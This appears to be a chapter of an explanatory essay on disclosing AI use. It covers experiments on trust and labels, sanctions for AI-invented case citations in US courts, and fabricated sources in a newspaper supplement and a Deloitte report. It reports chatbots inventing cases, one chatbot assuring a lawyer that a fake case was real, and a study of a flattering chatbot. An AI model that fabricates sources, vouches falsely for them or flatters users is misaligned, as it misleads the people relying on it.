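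## How readers respond when told that AI was used

Authors who disclose AI use usually lose some of their readers' trust. Experiments have repeatedly found that people think less of someone who admits to using AI, even when the work is identical. But readers do not always believe the text any less, and few experiments have tested whether disclosure helps them tell accurate texts from inaccurate ones.

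### What people think of someone who used AI

For *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, comparing people and firms that disclosed using AI with others that did not. Disclosure lowered trust every time. The university's own account, Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The students also trusted the professor less than one who had used a teaching assistant, according to notes on the paper by the academic Glessmer (2025).

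Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory also made no difference, according to *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, a summary from the journal that published the paper. So even a careful author like Dr Lind might lose readers' trust by honestly disclosing her use of AI, though nobody seems to have tested a statement as specific as her section-by-section account.

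Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, for instance with a detector. That gives authors a reason to disclose, but only if they think exposure is likely. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure did, an author who cared only about trust would keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure was below one half.

According to Glessmer, participants trusted a person who disclosed AI use even less than an AI system doing the same task alone, which is hard to explain by a fear of AI errors. Schilke and Reimann think the problem is legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), gives the example of a human resources manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. Colleagues may feel that she avoided using her own judgment, even if her shortlist is good. An experiment with short invented scenarios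 supported this explanation. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical and the person seem less committed and less authentic, which lowered trust.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), also finds that people suspect AI users of laziness, based on four experiments with 4,439 people. According to the same team's poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), employees in the first study expected others to see them as lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it elsewhere. In the second, participants judged AI users that way compared with both employees who had other help and employees who had none. In a hiring task that followed, where participants' own pay depended on their choices, those who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

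This last result suggests that the penalty may shrink as more people use AI. But Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among frequent users. The two findings are compatible, since a manager who uses AI every day may trust a candidate slightly less for using it and still hire them.

In a working paper titled *Research*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers judge the same code from an engineer. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, which is unfair. Lowering the rating at all is more defensible, because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if a model may have written it, just as a fluent page is weaker evidence of an author's. The reviewers would have been mistaken only if they had also decided that the code was worse.

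### Whether the message still persuades

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether people resist an argument once they know AI wrote it. In 2024, they asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or importing medicines. Each participant then read a message in favour of the policy and rated their support again. AI wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. The researchers told a third of the participants that the author was an "expert AI model", told another third that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

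The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI label barely changed this. The difference was 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Participants rated the message as about equally accurate under all three conditions and were about equally willing to share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not overlooked it. Older participants were an exception, because messages with the AI label persuaded them about three points less than messages with the human label.

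The interval is consistent with the AI label slightly reducing persuasion compared with no label, probably by less than two points out of nearly ten. The label may also have been more favorable than most, because it called the model an expert. Thirty-one percent of the participants who saw no label already thought that AI had written the message, so a label would have confirmed their belief.

Telling readers that AI was used can lower their opinion of the author without changing their opinion of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Irene Rae in which participants who were told that a writer had used AI thought the writer less qualified and less hard-working, but trusted the quality of the writing just as much. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports a similar result for advice. Participants who learned that AI had written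 the advice considered the source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to follow it.

People can hold both opinions because they have different evidence for each. Readers can weigh the reasons in a message about paying student athletes without knowing anything about the writer. They can't see the writer's effort or skill, so they judge these from what they are told about how the text was written. The heart patient, by contrast, has little to go on except who the author is. A label should therefore matter more when readers have to take what a text says on trust.

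Research on images fits this explanation. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on social media posts with AI-generated pictures reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody photographed the street, but an argument for flood defences is just as strong if a machine wrote it.

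Other studies have found that AI labels make arguments seem weaker. The 2024 survey describes one in which participants judged arguments less persuasive when they believed that AI had written them, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. But an argument may still change the minds of people who rate it as unpersuasive. Gallegos and colleagues measured each person's support before and after reading, which is a better test of whether the argument worked.

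Even blunt warnings may change people's opinion of a source more than its effect on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study of 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. A plain AI label had no significant effect on how participants saw the chatbot. Warnings about its flattery made it seem less objective but did little to reduce participants' openness to its advice. Such warnings might look effective in a survey about trust but would do little to protect readers.

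### Whether a label helps readers tell true from false

A label saying that AI was used can make readers more suspicious without making them better at judging accuracy. To test whether it improves their judgment, researchers need to show people an accurate text and an inaccurate one, each with and without the label. If the label helps, readers' belief in the two texts will differ more when the label is shown, with the accurate text believed more. If belief in both falls by the same amount, readers have become less trusting but no better at telling which text is accurate.

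Most of the experiments described so far could not test this. Schilke and Reimann, Reif and colleagues, and Acar and colleagues measured attitudes towards people. Gallegos and colleagues asked how accurate the messages seemed, but they had removed the errors beforehand, so they had no inaccurate message for comparison.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested how AI labels affect belief in true and false headlines. In the first of two experiments, nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them false. Labelling AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, with a similar drop for true and false headlines. Putting the label on human-written headlines also made people doubt them. Labelling false headlines as false had a much larger effect, lowering their perceived accuracy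 by 0.58 points.

In a Chinese experiment, a notice that posts were AI-generated made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible, narrowing the gap between them. For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people eight short posts on health and food safety in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all of them, four from accurate articles and four from rumours that scientists had debunked. Some carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Perhaps the mention of AI lent some authority to claims that readers would otherwise have dismissed. The size of the effects depended on participants' attitudes to AI, and the data come from spring 2024, when many people knew less about AI's mistakes.

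In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a plain AI label with one that reported fact-checking. They wrote short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing, some accurate and others full of made-up details, such as a fictional Chinese dynasty. Each of 81 participants rated three texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One text had no label, another had a "Made with AI" banner, and the third had a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified. The table gives the average ratings.

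| What readers saw | Accurate text | Inaccurate text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

Without a label, participants could not tell the accurate texts from the inaccurate ones. The verification panel produced by far the largest gap between the two. Accurate texts scored higher on average with the banner than without it, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' description of the banner as a crude penalty that also discounts accurate text. The banner did fairly well by the test of a useful label.

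However, that result is doubtful because the accurate texts differed in topic as well as label. The unlabelled one was always about quantum computing, while those with the banner were about matcha or silk. Participants may have found quantum computing less believable regardless of the label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every combination of topic, label and accuracy, and call for a study that does.

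The researchers also made sure the panel was always right, which gave it an unfair advantage. Their automatic method for scoring such texts was barely better than chance at picking out the false answers among 200 from a language model. So the experiment shows that readers will use accurate information about checking, but somebody still has to do the checking.

If AI wrote both a true text and a false one, a label that only mentions AI gives readers the same information about each. It can help them tell the two apart only by making them read more carefully, and the experiments of Altay and Gilardi and of Lin and Zhang give little sign that it does. The label would be informative if AI texts were usually less accurate than human ones, but even then it could not help readers choose between two AI texts.

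Labels may affect unlabelled content too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims but made people more receptive to false claims with human-made images. Participants seem to have taken a missing label as a sign of truth. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they tested headlines, so it may be limited to images, where people are more likely to equate "real" with "true".

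### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

In a Trusting News survey, about 94% of more than 6,000 news readers wanted journalists to disclose AI use. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) reports an August 2025 study of 727 Americans that examined which uses matter most. Each participant imagined being the reader or writer of a text made with AI, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a story, and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

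The scenarios varied in four ways:

- Replaceability: whether the writer could have produced something comparable without AI.
- Effort: how much work the writer put in.
- Intentionality: whether the writer steered the AI towards a definite plan or let it take the lead.
- Directness: how much of the AI's text went into the final version with little or no editing.

Directness multiplied the odds that a reader would call disclosure necessary (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) by about 2.6. The odds fell by about half if the writer could have managed without AI, and by about 70% if the writer had steered the AI closely. Neither the amount of effort nor the purpose of the text made a significant difference. The result for effort is a little surprising, because Reif and colleagues found that people think AI users are lazy. Readers may look down on a lazy writer without feeling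 entitled to know how hard the writer worked.

Readers and writers disagreed most about disclosure when the AI had taken the lead. Writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were then about 80% lower than readers'. When the writer had steered the AI closely, the statistical model's coefficients imply that the two groups almost agreed, at least with the other three features at their low settings. Close steering made readers less interested in disclosure. It also seemed to make writers slightly more willing to disclose, but the change among writers is small enough to be due to chance.

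Writers therefore seem least likely to see a need for disclosure when readers most want it. People who let a chatbot lead may not think of its contribution as something separate to report. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers give themselves too much credit for the result, or regard AI as a normal part of their software. In either case, a rule like Oxford University Press's, which lets authors decide which uses of AI are significant, depends on the judgment of the people most likely to underestimate those uses.

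The study measured opinions about imaginary texts, so it can't show what participants would disclose about their own work. None of the four features covered whether the writer had checked the text.

### Labels that say who checked the text

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment shows that a vague label can mislead. About 3,000 people in the United States and Britain rated ten headlines, and some of them first read a definition of the label "AI-generated". If the definition said that AI had improved the style, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label had no significant effect. If it said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, people believed and shared the headlines less. Participants who got no definition reacted much like this last group, so they apparently assumed that no journalist was involved.

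Altay and Gilardi's result seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that mild descriptions of AI use did not prevent a loss of trust. But Schilke and Reimann's participants judged a person, while Altay and Gilardi's judged a headline. Explaining that a journalist was involved may restore readers' belief in the article but not the journalist's reputation.

A fuller label can also do harm. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people to read short news articles that ChatGPT had adapted from real ones. They excluded six who had missed a disclosure, leaving 34. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure, then eight more with either a single line about AI or a detailed notice. The notice listed what the AI had done, said that a journalist or editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

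The one-line disclosure did not reduce trust. The detailed notice reduced it only for lifestyle news, where trust averaged 9.2 out of 15, compared with 9.9 without a disclosure. Half the participants would have subscribed to the outlet when they saw no disclosure, but only 28% would have after the detailed notices. Still, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed version. It also led them to look up an article's source more often, for 46% of articles instead of 31%. Careful readers should check sources, but more participants explained their choices by curiosity about the topic than by doubts about the article.

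The experiment doesn't show that human review fails to reassure people. The detailed notice was longer than the single line and listed the AI's tasks as well as the human review, so the list may have done harm that the review only partly offset. Everyone also read the articles without disclosure first, so they may have been tired or harder to impress by the later sessions. Because all the articles came from real news stories, the experiment couldn't show whether the notice would help anyone spot a false one.

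None of these experiments named the person who had checked the text. The closest may be a 2025 study of medical advice by Shekar and colleagues, which Glessmer also describes. Participants trusted answers more when they believed that a doctor had written them, but rated them no better when the answers were labelled as coming from a doctor assisted by AI. The label did not specify whether the doctor had checked anything. No experiment with a named checker seems to have been published yet.

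Such an experiment could use accurate and inaccurate versions of the same articles and divide readers into four groups. The first group would see no label, and the second would see "AI helped to write this article". The third would also be told that a person had reviewed it. The fourth would see a label such as "AI drafted this article. Dr Ana Ruiz, a cardiologist, checked every figure and reference", with an address for questions. Readers would rate how much they believed the article separately from their opinion of its author and of Ruiz.

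Assigning the labels at random would show researchers how readers react to a name. But Ruiz's name would then appear equally often on accurate and inaccurate articles, so readers would have no reason to let it widen the gap. In a second stage, researchers could plant errors in AI drafts and ask real specialists to correct them, telling half that their names would appear. They could then count the remaining errors and show readers the corrected articles with truthful labels. If named specialists caught more errors than anonymous ones, readers would have good reason to trust an article more when it named its checker.

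The experiment would have to be large. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 500 people per label to detect a three-point difference. With similar data, this experiment would need about twice as many people in each of its eight groups, or 8,000 in all, to detect a three-point change in the gap between accurate and inaccurate articles, unless each person read several articles. It would be worrying if readers believed anything with Ruiz's name on it, including the articles in which she missed the errors.

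## Invented citations in court filings

American courts require a named person to answer for every document filed with them. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep filing documents that cite cases made up by a chatbot, which lawyers call hallucinations. Two New York lawyers filed the best-known example in March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had paused that limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, reconstructed what they did next.

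Steven Schwartz did the research, although he had always practised in state courts and was not admitted to this federal one. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. When he then asked it to "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", ChatGPT made up cases to support the argument. It gave him only summaries and excerpts, and he quoted from these without seeing a full decision.

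His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and large grammatical errors but had not opened any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several of them, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then submitted copies or excerpts of eight. Schwartz had prepared them, and by then he had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and not found it.

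The *Varghese* decision named three real judges, but the clerk of the appeals court it was attributed to confirmed that it was not authentic. Its docket number belonged to one case and its citation to another. It began with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then turned to Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight to New York because of overbooking. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

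On 25 May, after Castel had raised the possibility of sanctions, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT. He said he had used it to "supplement" his research, but conceded at the hearing that he had done almost no other research. He also submitted screenshots in which ChatGPT assured him that *Varghese* was real. In May he said they showed that it had misled him, but in June he said they had confirmed his suspicions about it. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. He said things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

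### What a signature certifies

The sanction rested on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a document, or later argues for it, certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that, to the best of their knowledge, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims. The rule also covers people without lawyers, and it applies no matter who or what drafted the document. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. LoDuca broke the rule by signing without making any inquiry, and he would have broken it the same way if a trainee had invented the cases.

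By signing a filing, a lawyer therefore openly takes responsibility for its claims, roughly as a speaker does on the assurance view. But a lawyer can fail in that duty without being punished. Under the precedents Castel followed, a judge who raises the matter without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing a sanction. If the opponent raises it, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, after which unreasonable conduct is enough for a sanction. Federal courts in some other states, including Kansas, do not require bad faith in either situation. A lawyer who honestly believed a chatbot's invented citations might therefore escape a sanction in New York but be fined in Kansas.

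Lawyers also have professional duties, which the American Bar Association (ABA) applied to AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. As part of competence, lawyers must understand the benefits and risks of any generative AI tool they use, and keep up as these change, according to Law360's *ABA's 1st Generative AI Opinion Points Attys To Ethical Duties* (2024). Candour requires them to review AI output before giving it to a court and to correct errors, including false citations. Under the duty of supervision, managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff are trained and meet their obligations. The opinion is only advice, since the states discipline lawyers, but judges quote it when deciding what a competent firm should have done.

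### Five lawyers who signed the same brief

In February 2026, a federal judge had to divide responsibility among five lawyers from three firms. The *Memorandum and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas concerns a patent dispute between Lexos Media and the retailer Overstock. Lexos's expert had left out half of an agreed definition, and Overstock wanted the judge to exclude his testimony. Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, wrote Lexos's response and twice asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. The second time, he told it to act as a judge and "write an order that denies the motion to strike".

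One case in the response did not exist. Its number belonged to a Social Security appeal that had been before Judge Julie Robinson, who was now reading Seth's brief. The other cases were real, but the brief misquoted or misdescribed them. In one, the appeals court had actually approved excluding expert testimony based on a wrong definition. Someone who only checked whether the cases existed would have missed most of these errors.

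Seth asked Judge Robinson to blame him alone. She refused, because every lawyer who signs a filing has a duty to check it and cannot delegate that duty to someone else. All five lawyers had broken Rule 11, and she publicly admonished each of them. She based the other penalties on each lawyer's role in the violation.

| Lawyer | Role | What he did with the brief | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
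| Seth | Outside co-counsel | Drafted it with ChatGPT and checked no citations | $5,000, removal from the case, and a duty to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Joe | Lead lawyer and head of a Texas firm | Never looked at it | $3,000 |
| Kula | Senior lawyer at Joe's firm | Never reviewed it | $3,000 |
| Cooper | Local lawyer in Kansas | Read it the day it was due, but checked no citations | $1,000 |
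| Doell | Junior lawyer at Joe's firm | Made small edits | None |

Joe's firm banned AI, but Robinson did not accept the ban as an excuse because it came with no system for checking and did not bind outside lawyers such as Seth. She ordered Joe and Seth to file procedures for verifying citations. Cooper paid less, partly because he accepted that he should have checked. Doell's seniors had told him not to review the substance of Seth's work, and Robinson thought the admonishment was enough.

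Seth also argued that people had written about 95% of the brief. Robinson replied that, apart from some generic references, every citation had come from ChatGPT, including all the authority on the specific point in dispute. A small share of a text's words can supply most of its argument. The errors also hurt the client, since the corrected brief kept only three of the original case citations.

Each lawyer who signed the brief was still fully responsible for checking it, but the additional signatures may have made checking less likely, because each lawyer could assume that another had done it. That risk grows when a text passes through several organisations.

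Other courts have divided the penalties differently. In Delaware, a judge found three lawyers in breach but fined only two of them, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. In Oregon, a local lawyer had to pay 15% of the other side's costs for one set of briefs, or more than $14,000, and the lead lawyers the remaining $80,000 or more. The judge also dismissed the claims for good, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In another case, a judge admonished a junior lawyer and later fined the senior one who should have supervised her, as Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* reports.

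### Whether courts should ask for a separate statement

Some courts require more than a lawyer's signature on a filing. In June 2024, the federal court for western North Carolina ordered lawyers to certify that they had not used AI for research, except AI built into standard services such as Westlaw, and that a lawyer or paralegal had checked every citation. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

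Other courts rely on the lawyer's signature, which already makes the lawyer responsible for a filing under Rule 11. The federal court for eastern Texas reminds lawyers that this rule still applies when they use AI and that they must verify its output, but it does not require them to disclose that use. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate on AI use in 2023, then dropped the idea after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

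The objection is sound as far as the duty goes, because a lawyer who signs a brief has already certified a reasonable inquiry, and a second promise to check adds no new obligation. The second promise may not change behaviour much either. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that everything in his filing was true, without opening any of the cases it cited.

Supporters can reply that a specific question is harder to overlook than a general duty. Someone reading a brief for its flow might stop at a sentence saying they had opened every case. A false answer would be evidence of bad faith, which some judges need before they can impose a sanction. Judges and opponents could also use the statement to decide where to look first. In the Kansas case, Overstock's lawyers listed the errors in their reply, but Robinson did not notice the problem until December, five months after Lexos filed the brief.

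These replies are a better argument for having lawyers certify that they checked their citations than for having them certify whether AI was used. Four of the five Kansas lawyers did not know that Seth had used ChatGPT, so they could have certified in good faith that nobody had. An exemption for standard research tools creates another gap. In January 2026, a Pennsylvania judge fined a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations from a leading legal research tool, according to Law360's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026).

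As more lawyers use AI, statements disclosing this will also become less helpful to judges deciding which briefs to check closely, since nearly every brief could carry one. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A statement naming the person who opened the cited cases would remain useful, but no published study seems to compare error rates in courts with and without either kind of statement.

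### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely cited record of these errors. His database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October, 1,492 (68%) were in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is especially good because court information is easier to obtain there, so the share does not show that American lawyers are more careless.

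Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts decisions by courts and tribunals. He usually includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, though in some cases the use of AI was only alleged. He excludes fake citations with other causes and AI use that produced no errors. The database cannot include invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge mentioned them.

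Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first half or so of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the recent figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions from those months. Of the 150 cases he added between 10 October and late November, at most 117 can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older. Decisions also come long after the filings they concern. Robinson's 2026 decision, for example, concerns a brief by Seth from July 2025.

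Nobody seems to know the total number of AI-assisted filings, so none of these figures gives an error rate. As a hypothetical example, 376 cases would be about 0.4% of such filings if people filed 100,000 in the third quarter, but about 0.02% if they filed two million. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. An analysis in Law360 Canada, which found 211 non-existent cases across 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, calls the problem systemic. Both views could be right, because invented citations may be rare among filings and still turn up in courts all over a country.

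### Why people still file them

After the *Mata* case, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Lawyers already had a clear duty to check their citations, so something else must explain why the mistake continued.

The best-documented cause is misplaced trust in colleagues. LoDuca relied on a man he had worked with for more than 25 years, and Cooper relied on the Texas lawyers who had sent him the brief. Both admitted under penalty of perjury that they had not checked the citations, and people rarely make false admissions that hurt their own case. Such trust is normally sensible, but it failed here because the person each ultimately relied on had not done the research either.

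There is also good evidence of misplaced trust in tools. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, a lawyer for the insurer State Farm believed her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. Neither was true, and invented authorities appeared across eight filings. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before answering. Newer tools are probably better, and those rates are also for the researchers' test questions, so they do not show how often a lawyer's brief will contain an invented case.

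Lawyers often mention pressure, but usually when asking a judge for leniency. Seth's mother and aunt were dying when he wrote the Lexos brief. Robinson sympathised but pointed out that Seth could have asked a colleague for help or the court for more time. Lack of time explains less in the *Mata* case, since Schwartz had obtained an extra month but did not have a database with the cases he needed.

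It is harder to say whether people take the risk because they expect not to be caught. Opponents have a strong motive to look for fake cases, but they do not always find them. In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. According to ABA Journal, it also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted the court to the fakes and apparently had not noticed them. The refusal gives opponents a reason to check, but nobody knows how many fakes both they and the judge miss.

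Some lawyers keep citing false cases after a judge has caught them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer in a case called *Flycatcher* who cited more false cases in reply to the judge's order about sanctions, and again in a new brief. The lawyer protested that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations. The judge entered a default judgment against the client, so the client lost the case. A lawyer who keeps using the same faulty method while a judge is checking the results can't be counting on going unnoticed, and probably doesn't understand what is wrong with the method.

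People without lawyers account for most of the recorded cases, both in the United States and in the database as a whole. Professional rules and the ABA's opinion do not apply to them, and few of them can pay for a legal database. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, finds it unsurprising that they depend on free or cheap AI tools in a country where most people cannot afford a lawyer. The record does not show how many of them knew that AI could invent cases.

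People who represent themselves are still responsible for what they sign, and courts do penalise them. In June 2023, eight days before the *Mata* sanctions, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a man who had represented himself and cited two invented cases, and ordered him to pay fees and costs. A warning about Rule 11 is of limited use to someone who doesn't know where to look up a decision. The Free Law Project, a non-profit group for which Hicks writes, offers free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. A court could point people to such tools on the form they sign.

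## A newspaper supplement and a consultancy report with invented sources

When a court filing cites a fake case, the judge knows whom to question, because somebody signed the filing. Newspapers and consultancies often publish under the organisation's name alone, and a text may pass through several companies before it reaches readers. In 2025, two such texts turned out to cite works that did not exist: a reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times and a report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government.

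### Ten imaginary books

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the Sun-Times came with a supplement called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer". It recommended 15 books, of which only five existed, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. The others were invented titles credited to real authors, such as *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende. Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, quotes the apology in which the paper's owner described the supplement as "innocuous general content", such as hammock instructions and recipes. The Philadelphia Inquirer had run the supplement a few days earlier, and acknowledged in *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) that the AI-generated content broke its own AI policy.

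Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, had produced the list with AI. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he said in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. According to PEN America, he told readers on Facebook that he normally tries to vet what AI gives him but had "missed this content entirely".

Buscaglia wrote it for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made features to newspapers. eWeek reports that King Features required its writers to disclose AI use and dropped him because he had not. Any other editing King Features did failed to catch ten nonexistent books before it sold the feature to newspapers.

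The Sun-Times did not catch them either. An executive at Chicago Public Media, the paper's owner, told Koebler that nobody there had reviewed the section (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, 2025). The journalists' union said outsiders had produced it without the newsroom's knowledge, in a statement reprinted in Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025). Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reported that the paper had recently lost 20% of its editorial staff. That loss may have made bought-in pages more attractive, but nobody seems to have been responsible for reading them.

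Readers knew none of this. The list had no byline, and the paper did not make clear that the supplement came from outside. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, called this omission and the errors "equally unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem*. She was right to treat the omission as a separate failure. Readers who trusted the list relied on a reputation that Sun-Times reporters had earned with other work, and those reporters had never seen the list.

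Buscaglia tried to take all the blame. He wrote to NPR that the mistake had "nothing to do with the Sun-Times", because the paper trusted the content it bought (*How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*). Sandeep Seth made a similar offer in the Kansas patent case, and the judge refused it. Buscaglia's account explains how the error arose, but someone who bought the Sun-Times had no dealings with him and would naturally complain to the paper. Bell accepted this. The paper replaced the supplement in its electronic edition with a letter from her and did not charge subscribers for the premium edition.

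### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automatically penalises people on income support. Part of the job was to compare the system's code with the law. Deloitte charged about A$440,000 (US$290,000) and delivered a 237-page report dated 4 July 2025.

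Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He told the Associated Press (2025) that the book was either an AI invention "or the world's best kept secret". Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August.

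Emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that six footnotes cited the same non-existent book by Crawford, with different page numbers each time. The report also quoted two sentences by a "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name is Davies, and her order contains neither those paragraphs nor those sentences. Rudge thought this was the more serious error because it misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report.

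On 1 July, three days before Deloitte delivered the report, a department official listed broken web links in eleven footnotes under "formatting issues". Staff later checked every footnote and confirmed that all eleven links belonged to genuine sources. The invented books and articles had no links, so checking links could not have revealed them. In the later check, staff marked more than 40 references for review. Some had small faults, such as a misspelt name, but staff could not find others.

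Deloitte at first played down the errors, assuring the department in writing on 22 August that they were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the newspaper asked about the invented quotation, which was in the main text.

In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that its team had used AI just before delivery to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. It added that staff had reviewed the output and caught some of the errors. But six weeks later its chief executive apologised, writing in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Paoli (2025) points out in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Britain's accounting regulator had warned in June of that year that the four biggest firms, including Deloitte, were not monitoring how AI affected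 the quality of their audits.

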